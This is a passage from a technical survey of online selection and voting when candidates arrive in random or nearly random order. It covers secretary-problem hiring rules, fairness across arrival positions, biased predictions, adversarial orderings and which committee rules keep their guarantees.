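This calculation covers only one example, and majority voting has no constant guarantee under random arrival. The adversary can make a bad order likely by sending many more copies of some candidates than of others. Suppose there is one copy of candidate 1, nine of candidate 2, 81 of candidate 3 and 729 of candidate 4. A copy of candidate 3 can be the final winner only if no copy of candidate 4 arrives after it. This requires the last of the 810 copies of candidates 3 and 4 to be a copy of candidate 3, which has probability 1/10. For the same reason, candidates 1 and 2 each win with probability at most 1/10. A copy of candidate 4 therefore wins with probability at least 70%, at seven times the lowest cost, and the average ratio is at least 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.2.

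With more positions and larger multiples, the construction's average ratio grows without limit, but slowly, on the order of log m / log log m for m candidates. The construction relies on majority cycles, such as 2 beating 1, 3 beating 2 and 1 beating 3. If one candidate beats every other, majority voting elects her whatever order the candidates arrive in. Ghasemi and colleagues show that a candidate who beats another in a majority vote has at most three times the other's cost, so the distortion in that case is at most 3.

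In *A New Perspective on Implementation by Voting Trees*, Fischer, Procaccia and Samorodnitsky study a similar process, in which the winner of each majority vote faces a randomly drawn challenger and candidates who have lost can be drawn again. After enough rounds, the winner beats at least about half of the other candidates on average. But so does a candidate drawn at random, and the number of candidates someone beats is a poor guide to her distance from the voters.

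No random-arrival rule can do better than the best offline lottery, because an offline rule could shuffle the candidates itself and then run the online rule. For metric distortion, the best guarantee under random arrival therefore lies between 2.11, the lower bound for offline lotteries, and 3, which choosing a random voter's favorite achieves in any arrival order. Ghasemi and colleagues leave random arrival to future work.

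## Fairness to the candidates themselves

JR, PJR, EJR and distortion are all criteria for how well an outcome serves the voters. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin also use fairness to mean fairness among the decision-makers, so each half of the hiring board should get a colleague it values. An applicant, however, wants a reasonable chance of getting the job, and wants that chance to depend on her merits rather than on when she is interviewed.

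A rule can be fair to voters and still treat applicants very unevenly. Greedy Budgeting never leaves either field of the hiring board without a colleague, but it always hires the first applicant, because her field still has its whole budget. The chance of being hired then falls to 53% for the second applicant, 27% for the third, 13% for the fourth, 7% for the fifth and zero for the sixth. Online MES, by contrast, always rejects the first two applicants, whatever their scores.

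### A fair draw for unequal places

Each applicant has probability 1/m of landing in any given position. If a rule ignores names, two applicants with identical ballots therefore have the same chance of a job before the shuffle, but their chances differ once they know their positions.

Suppose there is one job and the employer uses the 1/e rule, observing the first t applicants. As shown earlier, the job is still open at position i > t with probability t/(i − 1). The applicant there is independently the best so far with probability 1/i, so her chance is

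$$\frac{t}{i(i-1)}.$$

With six applicants and two observed, this gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job, rank unknown | 0 | 0 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Chance of the job for the best applicant | 0 | 0 | 100% | 66.7% | 50% | 40% |

In the remaining third of cases, nobody gets the job. If the employer must hire someone, the last applicant is hired in those cases, which raises her chance from 6.7% to 40% and makes the last position the most attractive. With 100 applicants and no requirement to hire, the first 37 have no chance, the 38th has a 2.6% chance, and the last has a 0.37% chance.

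### Choosing when to arrive

Buchbinder, Jain and Singh point out in *Secretary Problems via Linear Programming* that applicants who know the rule want to delay early interviews and move late ones up to just after the cutoff. If they can reschedule, the order is no longer random, and the rule's guarantee, which depends on random order, no longer applies.

Suppose the four strongest of six applicants all avoid the first two slots and otherwise come in random order. The two weakest then come first and set the standard for the rest. All four later applicants meet it, so the employer hires whoever comes third, and the chance of hiring the best applicant falls from 42.8% to 25%. Greedy Budgeting instead gives applicants a reason to arrive early, but its PJR guarantee for approval ballots holds in every order.

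### The same chance at every position

Buchbinder and colleagues look for rules that give every place in the arrival order the same chance of the job, so that an applicant gains nothing by changing places. They find the best such rule by linear programming, a method for maximizing a linear formula subject to linear constraints.

They first describe the ordinary secretary problem in this way. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the rule hires the applicant at position i. It is only worth hiring her if she is the best so far, which has probability 1/i whatever happened earlier, and the job must still be open, so

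$$i\,p_i \;\le\; 1-(p_1+\dots+p_{i-1}).$$

She is then the best of all with probability i/m, so the chance of success is $\frac1m\sum_i i\,p_i$. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy the constraints correspond to an actual rule. Solving the linear programme therefore gives the best rule, and any further requirement can be added as another constraint.

Now require all the $p_i$ to equal a single number p. It can then pay to hire someone who is not the best so far, because late positions also need their share of hires. Let $f_i$ be the chance that the best applicant gets the job if she comes at position i. The programme becomes

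$$\text{maximize } \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad f_i\le ip,\quad f_i\le 1-(i-1)p,\quad p\le \frac1m.$$

The limit ip holds because the rule has no information yet that distinguishes the best applicant from any other who is the best so far, and the applicant at position i is the best so far with probability 1/i. The limit 1 − (i − 1)p is the probability that the job is still open.

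For six applicants, the best choice is p = 1/7:

| Position | Whom the rule hires if the job is open | Chance of the job for the best applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the applicant, with probability 1/7 | 1/7 |
| 2 | the best so far, with probability 1/3 | 2/7 |
| 3 | the best so far, with probability 3/5 | 3/7 |
| 4 | the best so far | 4/7 |
| 5 | the best so far, or the second-best with probability 2/3 | 3/7 |
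| 6 | any of the three best so far | 2/7 |

An applicant who does not know her rank now has a 1/7 chance of being hired, whatever her position in the arrival order. The employer hires the best applicant with probability 5/14, or 35.7%, compared with 42.8% under the 1/e rule.

For large m, write p = c/m. Adding up the limits gives a success probability of

$$1-\frac{1}{4c}-\frac{c}{2},$$

which is highest at c = 1/√2. The result is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, against 0.37 for the 1/e rule. Equal treatment of positions thus costs the employer about a fifth of the chance of success. The rule also leaves the job open 29% of the time and sometimes hires an applicant who is worse than one it rejected. Removing either drawback lowers the success probability to 1/4. A rule that only hires applicants better than all their predecessors needs c = 1/2, so it hires someone only half the time, and a rule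 that always hires needs c = 1.

The same approach works for auctions in which bidders can choose when to arrive. A follow-up, *Incentives in Online Auctions via Linear Programming*, gives an auction in which bidders do best by arriving at their assigned time and bidding truthfully. Its competitive ratio for revenue is 3/16.

### Applicants who know how good they are

The equal chances hold only for someone who considers every rank equally likely. In the last table, the best applicant would prefer to arrive fourth, while the worst of the six can get the job only if she arrives first, before there is anyone to compare her with. Chakraborty and Gupta (2026) state this limitation explicitly in *Arrival-Time Incentive Compatibility in Random Order Online Bipartite Matching*, and suspect that no rule can guarantee a constant chance of success if applicants know their own ranks.

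Suppose a hiring rule only compares applicants with one another, and an applicant of a given rank has the same chance of getting the job wherever she falls in the arrival order. Such a rule hires the best of m applicants with probability at most 1/m, which is no better than picking at random. The first arrival gets the job with some probability q that cannot depend on her rank, since the employer has nobody to compare her with. Every applicant therefore has chance q in every position. There is only one job, so m · q is at most 1, and q is at most 1/m.

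### Equal positions on a committee

With several seats, a board can split the arrivals into equal segments and use the equal-chance rule within each. Chakraborty and Gupta use such blocks to assign arriving users to servers when users only care about being served. If the segment rule for submodular scores uses the equal-chance rule in each segment, the earlier proof still holds with 0.29 in place of 1/e. Every position then has the same chance of a seat, and for long segments the guarantee is about 0.14 of the best score instead of 0.17. About 29% of the seats stay empty, and the board cannot give them to the last arrivals without making the positions unequal. The version of the equal-chance rule that always hires fills every seat and guarantees about 0.13.

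When the committee is subject to caps, giving every arrival position the same chance can greatly reduce the total value of the hires. Chakraborty and Gupta prove this for users who can only use certain servers, and their argument also covers a board that may hire at most one person from each category. Suppose there are 20 applicants, all worth 1 point. If they all belong to one category, the board can hire only one, so equal treatment gives each position at most a 1/20 chance of being hired. If they all belong to different categories, the board could hire everyone, but the first arrival looks the same as in the other case. Her chance is therefore still at most 1/20, and equal treatment limits everyone else to the same chance. The board then expects to hire at most one person, whereas without the equal-treatment requirement it could hire all 20 by taking the first applicant from each category.

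### Groups that cannot be compared

Applicants may also come from backgrounds so different that no common ranking is credible. In *Fairness and Bias in Online Selection*, Correa, Cristi and colleagues (2021) divide applicants into groups and let the employer compare only members of the same group. For each group j, the employer knows the probability $p_j$ that its best member is the best applicant overall. The employer aims to hire the best applicant overall.

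An offline employer would always choose from the group with the highest probability, even if that probability is only slightly higher than the others. An online employer does better to consider every group. Each group gets its own time threshold, and the employer hires the first applicant who arrives after her group's threshold and is the best of her group so far.

If two large groups are equally likely to contain the best applicant, both thresholds have the same value t. When the best member of a group arrives at a later time τ, the job is still open if the best earlier arrival in each group came before t, which has probability (t/τ)². The chance of hiring the best member of either group is therefore

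$$2\int_t^1\frac{t^2}{\tau^2}\,d\tau \;=\; 2t(1-t),$$

which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at t = 1/2. This is also the competitive ratio. For three groups it is 0.58, and it approaches 1 as the number of groups grows. Ramsey, Kuchta and colleagues (2026), in *On a Secretary Problem with Two Equal-Sized Pools of Candidates*, calculate the optimum for two groups of any given equal size. With four applicants in each, the chance of getting the best of either group is 62%. With 100 in each it is 50.5%.

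The thresholds limit the disparity when the groups have unequal probabilities. Suppose the best applicant is a woman with probability 60% and a man with probability 40%. The optimal rule starts considering women at time 0.43 and men at time 0.60. With many applicants, it hires a woman in 51% of cases, a man in 23% and nobody in 26%. It hires the best applicant overall with probability 26%, compared with 22% for a rule that looks only at women. Correa and colleagues say their bound means the rule picks a woman "at most 33% more often". The 33% is a difference in percentage points, since 51% is more than twice 23%.

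The rule also depends on who sets the probabilities. If an employer wrongly believes there is only a 10% chance that the best applicant is a man, the rule hires a man in 4% of cases.

In one experiment, Correa and colleagues drew random scores for groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 applicants and assumed that each group was equally likely to contain the best applicant. Their rule chose about equally often from all four groups. Picking a group at random and running the 1/e rule within it was just as balanced, but their rule found the best member of a group 1.72 times as often. On a Portuguese bank's phone call records, with clients in five age groups, it did so 1.76 times as often.

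The plain 1/e rule, which compares everyone, almost always chose from the largest group in the first experiment. Correa and colleagues call this unfair. But all scores came from the same distribution, so if they are comparable, the largest group contains the best applicant 90% of the time. Choosing equally from all groups gives a member of the smallest group roughly 1,000 times the chance of a member of the largest. That difference is justified only if scores are not comparable across groups, or if the groups have a claim to equal treatment.

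### Predictions that may be biased

An employer may have a predicted score for each applicant before the interviews begin, perhaps from a machine-learning system. Fujii and Yoshida designed a rule that hires the applicant with the highest prediction unless it first meets one whose prediction is off by more than 64.6%. Balkanski, Ma and Maggiori (2024) show in *Fair Secretaries with Unfair Predictions* that this rule can give the best applicant no chance of being hired. Suppose there are two applicants, one worth 1.25 points with an accurate prediction and the other worth 1 point with a prediction of 1.5. The 50% error is too small to make the rule abandon the predictions, so it hires the weaker applicant whichever one is interviewed first. The employer still gets 80% of the best score, so a guarantee on the score alone does not reveal the problem.

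Balkanski and colleagues' rule hires the best applicant with probability at least 1/16, whatever the predictions are. The person hired always scores below the best applicant by at most four times the largest prediction error. Applicants arrive at times between 0 and 1. An applicant who arrives after time 1/2 and beats everyone before her gets the job unless the highest prediction exceeds her score by at least the largest error seen so far. If the applicant with the highest prediction arrives by time 1/2 or is not the best so far, the rule rejects her only if someone still to come has a prediction that could match her actual score, allowing for the errors seen so far. The last such person to arrive gets the job if it is still open.

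In the hardest case of the proof, the best applicant is certain to be hired if she arrives in the second half but before the applicant with the highest prediction, and the best of the others arrives in the first half. This has probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16. Better constants would raise the guarantee to 0.074. Balkanski and colleagues cite a result by Choo and Ling implying that no rule that gets the full score when predictions are perfect can guarantee the best applicant more than about a 1/3 chance of being hired. In simulations with 100 applicants of nearly equal value and uninformative predictions, Balkanski and colleagues' rule hired the best one about as often as the 1/e rule, while the rules that relied on the predictions did so only about 1% of the time.

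The guarantee is much weaker for k seats. With at least 52 seats, each of the k/2 best applicants gets a seat with probability at least 1/1,024, whereas the replacement rule, which ignores predictions, gives each of the k best a probability of at least 1/e. Balkanski and colleagues also assume that the interview reveals an applicant's true score, so their rule corrects for biased predictions but not for biased interviewers.

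### When the employer knows what a good score is

Arsenis and Kleinberg (2022), in *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities*, ask for more than an equal chance for every arrival position. They use the prophet model, where the employer knows the distribution of each applicant's score. Identity-independent fairness requires that any two applicants with the same score have the same chance of the job. Time-independent fairness requires that an applicant with a given score have the same chance in every arrival order. One rule can satisfy both and still guarantee half of the expected best score, the same guarantee as without them.

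Suppose six applicants' scores come from the same distribution, and the employer must give everyone who scores in the top sixth of that distribution a 1/2 chance of the job. The employer hires the first applicant with probability 1/2 if she qualifies. The job is still open for the sixth applicant with probability only 7/12, so if it is open and she qualifies, the employer hires her with probability 6/7, which gives her a chance of 7/12 × 6/7 = 1/2. This works because the employer can recognize a good score at the first interview. An employer who can only compare applicants can't do that, which is why the same demand reduced the comparison-based rule to a random pick.

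The rule in this example leaves the job open half the time. Arsenis and Kleinberg prove that if the employer must hire someone, no rule satisfying either kind of fairness can guarantee a constant fraction of the best score.

### Is an equal chance before the draw enough?

With one job, most applicants will be disappointed, but a lottery over positions at least favours nobody. Before the draw, the best applicant has reason to prefer the 1/e rule, because in the example with six applicants it gives her a 42.8% chance of being hired, compared with 35.7% under the equal-chance rule. The equal-chance rule would help applicants who draw an early slot, at the expense of the best applicant and the employer.

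An applicant in an early slot has to prepare for and attend an interview that she cannot pass. The employer knows when she arrives that her slot rules her out, however qualified she is. It is little comfort that she might have drawn a better slot. The draw may also be unequal in practice if people with flexible jobs can reschedule more easily.

Fairness in expectation is also generally a weaker requirement than fairness in the actual outcome. In *Fair Prophets*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) study how to divide a budget among n recipients who arrive one at a time, with known distributions for how much each will benefit. An online rule can guarantee half of what an offline rule achieves when the aim is to maximize the smallest expected benefit, but only 1/n of it when the aim is to maximize the expected value of the smallest actual benefit.

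An equal draw answers the complaint that the employer favoured someone, but an applicant may still complain that the interview was pointless. The equal-chance rule only partly addresses this, since a brilliant applicant interviewed first among 100 still has less than a 1% chance of being chosen. Past data would help more. Arsenis and Kleinberg show that two earlier samples from each applicant's distribution are enough to satisfy both of their requirements and still guarantee a constant fraction of the best score. If a department's new applicants resemble those of earlier years, it can use the old scores to judge what a good applicant is and give even the first person it interviews a real chance.

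## How much randomness the guarantees need

In practice, some arrival orders may be more likely than others, the order may depend on the candidates' quality, or the board may not know how many candidates will come. The 1/e rule illustrates how much each of these departures from random arrival can weaken the guarantee.

### Agendas and early applicants

If an official sets the agenda, the order is no longer uniformly random. Suppose there are six applicants and the rule observes the first two before it can hire anyone. An official who can guess the scores can put the two weakest applicants first and a favourite third, and the rule will hire the favourite. This works for any applicant except the two weakest. With 100 applicants, of whom the rule observes the first 37, the official can get any of the top 63 hired, or keep the best applicant out by putting her first.

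The order can also depend on quality without anyone planning it. Suppose the best applicant tends to apply early. Her arrival time is the earlier of two uniform draws from [0, 1], while everyone else draws once. She then falls into the observation phase with probability 60% instead of 37%. Her arrival time u has density 2(1 − u), and if the observation phase ends at time s < u, the job is still open for her with probability s/u. The chance of hiring her is therefore

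$$\int_s^1 2(1-u)\,\frac{s}{u}\,du \;=\; 2s\left(\ln\frac1s-1+s\right).$$

At s = 1/e this is 2/e², or about 0.27, compared with 0.37 under random arrival. A board that knows about the tendency can raise the chance to 0.32 by stopping its observation at time 0.20. If the best applicant instead applies at the later of two draws, the ordinary 1/e rule does better than usual and hires her with probability 0.47.

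### When nobody knows how many will come

Suppose the board expects 100 applicants and observes 37, but a different number come, in random order.

| Applicants who actually come | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hiring the best | 0 | 22.5% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 12.2% |

Overestimating the number of applicants does more harm than underestimating it. The chance of selecting the best applicant falls by two-fifths if half the expected number arrive, but by less than a sixth if twice the expected number arrive.

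If an adversary chooses the number of candidates and the board knows only an upper limit N, *On Variants of the Matroid Secretary Problem* (2011) shows that no rule that only ranks candidates can guarantee a constant chance of success, independent of N. To see why, let $a_i$ be the probability that the rule hires the candidate at position i if she is the best so far. With m candidates, the chance of success is the average of $a_1$ to $a_m$. If this average is at least α for every m up to N, then $\sum_i a_i/i$ is at least α·H(N), where H(N) is the N-th harmonic number. The probability of hiring someone is at least this sum and at most 1, so α is at most 1/H(N). Making all the $a_i$ equal achieves 1/(1 + H(N − 1)). For N = 1,000, the best guarantee is between 11.8% and 13.4%.

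Suppose a board knows the probability of each possible number of applicants. For each i, let p_i be the probability that at least i applicants come and the best of the first i is the best of all. Let θ be the largest p_i, reached at i = k. *Secretary Problems with Random Number of Candidates* (2023) proves that no rule succeeds with probability above θ. The 1/e rule designed for k applicants succeeds with probability at least about θ/e.

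The best rule may then need more than one cutoff. *A Stackelberg Game based on the Secretary Problem* (2024) mentions a case in which either two applicants or a very large number N come, with equal probability. The board should hire the second applicant if she beats the first, since there is an even chance nobody else will come. If a third applicant appears, the board knows N are coming and should go back to observing until about position N/e. This strategy succeeds with probability 34%.

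A known deadline can replace a known number of applicants. If each applicant independently arrives at a uniformly random time between 1 and 31 March, the board can observe until a fraction s = 1/e (about 37%) of the month has passed. If the best applicant arrives later, at fraction u, the job is still open with probability at least s/u, however many people apply, so the chance of success is at least 1/e. *The Best-or-Worst and the Postdoc problems with random number of candidates* (2018) credits this bound to F. T. Bruss.

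### One random sample

Some rules keep their guarantees when only the initial sample is random and an adversary orders all later arrivals. One such rule rejects the first half of the candidates and then hires the next candidate who beats everyone in that half.

Suppose six candidates are ranked from 1 (the best) to 6. If the first half consists of 2, 4 and 6, only candidate 1 beats all three, so the rule hires her whatever the order of the second half. If the first half consists of 3, 4 and 6, the adversary puts candidate 2 before candidate 1, and the rule hires candidate 2. The rule therefore succeeds exactly when 2 is in the first half and 1 is not, which has probability 0.3, compared with 0.392 when the whole order is random.

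Even without seeing who is in the sample, the adversary can plan in advance to send candidates from worst to best, which puts candidate 2 before candidate 1 whenever both are in the second half.

Entropy measures how random an order is, and roughly equals the number of fair coin tosses needed to generate it. By Gupta and Singla's formulas, a full shuffle of 100 candidates takes about 525 bits, while choosing a random half of them takes about 96.

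### Orders that are only nearly random

Much less randomness is enough if it is of the right kind. *Secretary Problems with Non-Uniform Arrival Order* (Kesselheim, Kleinberg and Niazadeh, 2015) proposes two conditions. The simpler one requires that for every set of r candidates, where r is small, each of their r! possible relative orders has probability at least (1 − δ)/r!, for some small δ.

The guarantees can fail even when any two applicants are equally likely to come in either order. Suppose the board tosses a coin to decide whether to interview alphabetically from A or from Z, which gives every pair this property. If the best applicant is first in the alphabet and the second-best is next, the 1/e rule always fails. It rejects the best applicant while still observing if interviews start from A, and hires the second-best or someone earlier if they start from Z. Other rules would do better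 on this profile, but Kesselheim and colleagues prove that an adversary can limit any rule's chance of success to 3/log₂ m if there are only two possible orders.

If all six orders of any three candidates are equally likely, a rule that picks its cutoff uniformly at random among the positions has a constant chance of hiring the best candidate. The second-best candidate comes before the best with probability 1/2. When that happens, each other candidate is between them with probability 1/3, so on average about a third of all positions lie between them. The cutoff falls there with probability about 1/3, in which case the rule hires the best candidate. Its chance of success is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. For δ above 0, the guarantee is (1 − δ)²/(6(1 + δ)).

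The other condition brings the guarantee close to 1/e. It divides the arrivals into q equal blocks and requires that any p candidates land in any given combination of blocks with probability at least (1 − δ)/qᵖ. The 1/e rule then succeeds with probability at least

$$\frac1e-\frac{e+1}{q}-\delta-\left(1-\frac1e\right)^{p-1}.$$

This is 31% for 100 blocks, groups of 11 and δ = 0.01. The proof uses only the positions of the p best candidates, so it also holds when order and quality are slightly linked. If the best candidate is up to 10% less likely to land in some blocks than under a fair shuffle, and everyone else arrives at random, δ is 0.1.

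Kesselheim and colleagues show that the least entropy needed for a constant chance of success is of order log log m. A random list of about 33,000 orderings of 1,000 candidates almost certainly satisfies the condition for triples with δ = 0.1. The board can publish such a list and pick one ordering from it with about 15 coin tosses, whereas a full shuffle takes about 8,500. The guaranteed chance of success is then 12%, even if the adversary knows the list.

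Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kesselheim and colleagues construct arrival orders in which the arrangement of early candidates encodes the position of the best one. A rule with unlimited computing power can decode that position and select the best candidate, but any practical rule almost always fails. They conclude that there is probably no simple condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

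With several seats, how much of the guarantee survives depends on the rule. If the block condition holds for groups of at least k candidates, a slightly modified version of Kleinberg's rule still works well: the fraction of the best total it loses approaches zero as the number of seats grows. An algorithm by Korula and Pál, which matches arriving candidates to positions, guarantees a constant fraction of the best total in a uniform order, but no constant fraction under the condition on relative orders, for any fixed group size r.

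### A few planted candidates

In one variant of the model, the arrival order is random except for a few candidates. Bradac and colleagues let an adversary choose every candidate's score and the arrival times of some candidates, called red. The others, called green, then draw random arrival times, and the selection rule has no access to the colours.

No rule can reliably hire the best green candidate. Suppose nine red candidates have rising scores and the best green candidate scores higher than all of them. When she arrives, she looks just like the next red one, so no rule hires her with probability above 1/10. Bradac and colleagues therefore compare their rules with the best total possible for k seats from the green candidates other than the top one. For one seat, this benchmark is the second-best green candidate.

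If the number of seats k is at least some fixed power of (log m)/ε, the rule gets within a fraction ε of this benchmark. For one seat, the expected score is at least of order 1/(log\* m)² of the benchmark, where log\* m is the number of times one must take the logarithm of m to get down to 1, which is at most 5 for any realistic m. This guarantee holds even if only two candidates are green.

One ingredient is a delayed observation phase. The rule ignores everyone until time 0.1, observes until 0.55, and then hires the first candidate who beats everyone in that window. A brilliant candidate planted at the very start no longer does harm. If no red candidate in the window is as good as the second-best green one, the rule hires someone at least as good as the second-best green candidate whenever that candidate arrives in the window and the best green one arrives after the window. This happens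 with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%.

An adversary who knew which window the algorithm used could plant a candidate in it, so the full algorithms choose at random among several intervals. They also sometimes hire at a random position. If a red candidate is worth m times the benchmark, a random hire matches the benchmark on average. So if the adversary uses enormous scores to mislead the algorithms, she also gives them a chance to hire an excellent candidate.

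These algorithms need only a constant-factor estimate of m. If the green candidates are a fixed share of all arrivals, a rule can estimate m by counting how many arrive in the first half of the time.

### Learning from earlier applicants

A board may have records of earlier applicants whom it can no longer hire. Kaplan, Naori and Raz (2019) model this in *Competitive Analysis with a Sample and the Secretary Problem*. An adversary chooses m + h candidates, and the board sees h of them, picked at random, before the process starts. The other m then arrive in an adversarial order. The benchmark is the expected score of the best of these m.

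If h is smaller than m, the rule hires the first arrival who beats everyone seen so far, including the h earlier applicants. Suppose the best of all m + h candidates is among the arrivals. The second-best is then among the earlier applicants with probability

$$\frac{h}{m+h-1},$$

in which case the rule is certain to hire the best. Kaplan and colleagues prove that this fraction is the rule's competitive ratio and that no rule does better. For 100 arrivals, 25 earlier applicants give 20% and 99 give 50%. More data does not help beyond that point, because 1/2 is essentially the limit in an adversarial order.

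If the arrivals also come in random order, at least m earlier applicants raise the achievable ratio to 1 − 1/e, or 63%. But no rule achieves the best ratio in both settings. With a large sample, a rule that guarantees a fraction c in adversarial order can guarantee at most 1 − c in random order. The board can choose a rule that guarantees 50% in adversarial order, but that rule can guarantee at most 50% in random order. Kaplan and colleagues also give a rule that guarantees 37% in adversarial order and 63% in random order.

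The conflict is milder in some other problems, such as facility location. The Huang and Jiang rule described earlier has a factor of 2.42 in random order but can fail badly in adversarial order. Their second rule has a factor of 2.59 in random order and keeps the best possible order of growth in adversarial order. It does this by continuing to open new facilities with a small probability late in the sequence, when a rule designed only for random order would stop.

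### Asking about those still to come

Information about future candidates can also make up for missing randomness. Soto and Valdevenito let the employer ask a trusted auditor how many of the remaining candidates are better than the best one so far. The employer can ask only between arrivals, after rejecting the latest candidate. The table gives the best possible chance of hiring the top candidate.

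| Arrival order | No question | One question | Unlimited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.368 | 0.448 | 0.5 |
| Random sample, then an order the adversary fixed before the sampling | 0.25 | at least 0.368, exact value open | 0.423 |
| Random sample, then an order the adversary chooses after seeing the sample | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Adversarial | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |

After a random sample, a single question restores the 1/e guarantee. Suppose the sample contains a fraction s of the candidates, and the auditor answers that j of the others are better than the best of the sample. The rule picks a number from 1 to j at random and hires the candidate who comes in that place among those j. It succeeds with probability 1/j, whatever order the adversary chooses. With many candidates, the answer is j with probability s(1 − s)ʲ, so the chance of success is

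$$\sum_{j\ge1}\frac{s(1-s)^j}{j}\;=\;s\ln\frac1s,$$

which is 1/e at s = 1/e. Without any randomness in the order, even unlimited questions do not improve on a random pick.

### Which voting rules would keep their guarantees

Neither Do and colleagues nor Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin analyse their rules under these weaker assumptions, so the table and the reasons below are inferences from the proofs.

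| Rule and guarantee | Random sample, then adversarial order | One planted candidate | Unknown m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Budgeting: PJR for approvals | survives | survives | survives, but seats may stay empty |
| Online Nash: fraction of the best Nash welfare | fails | falls by a fraction of about 1/k | survives with arrival times |
| Online MES: EJR with a known probability, each voter supporting one candidate | survives with a lower probability | fails | survives with arrival times |

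Greedy Budgeting's guarantees, including JR for scores, hold in every order and do not depend on m, as shown earlier. Without a random order, the rule would lose only any advantage that randomness gives on particular profiles, such as the one where it satisfied EJR 76% of the time.

Online Nash needs randomness throughout, because after a single random sample an adversary could still put all the remaining good candidates into one segment. The proof would still hold if candidates were assigned to random segments and a random half of each segment came first, even if an adversary ordered the other half. With the reject-half rule in each segment, the chance of hiring the candidate with the largest gain would be 1/4 instead of 1/e, and the guarantee would fall from 0.17 to 0.13 of the best score. One planted candidate can spoil the selection only in her own segment.

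For Online MES, suppose the board observes a random half of the candidates and an adversary orders the rest. If the k offline winners are all in the second half and the next k candidates in MES's fixed ranking are all in the first, those next k form the reference committee. Each winner then displaces one of them and gets a seat, in whatever order the winners arrive. With many candidates, this happens with probability (1/4)^k, or 6% with two seats, compared with 13.5% under random arrival. The guarantee fails if an offline winner whom EJR requires is planted in the observation phase, because the rule rejects everyone in that phase.

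If applicants arrive at random times within a known period, Online Nash can divide the period into k equal parts, and Online MES can observe for the first 37% of it. Neither guarantee requires knowing the number of applicants, m, but without knowing m the board cannot tell when to start filling empty seats.

### Drawing lots

A board can create a random order by drawing lots if it has all the names before the first interview and every applicant can take any slot. With all the names, the board also knows m. The draw has to come after applications close, because otherwise an official who knows the order could add a candidate in a useful position. Applicants who swap slots afterwards undo the draw. Drawing lots also does not correct for jurors who become stricter during the day.

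The main drawback of a draw is delay. The first applicants must wait until the last have applied, and good ones may not stay available. In the earlier example where the best applicant tends to apply early, the 1/e rule hires her with probability 2/e² if the board interviews people as they apply. With a draw, the probability is 1/e times the chance that she is still available, so the draw is worthwhile only if she waits with probability above 2/e, or 74%. If the board instead adjusts its cutoff to the early arrivals, that threshold rises to 88%. If the best applicants tend to apply late, a draw lowers the chance of hiring the best even if everyone waits.

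Shuffling each week's applicants separately avoids most of the delay but doesn't produce a random sample of the whole pool. If the strongest people apply in the first week, they still fall in the observation phase. Records from earlier years can help only if those applicants resemble the new ones.

Without a draw, the board can at least check whether past arrivals had the property its rule needs. Gupta and Singla suggest testing the property that a proof uses instead of assuming a uniform order. For the reject-half rule, the board would count how often the best applicant came in the second half and the second-best in the first. In a random order, this happens in slightly more than a quarter of searches.
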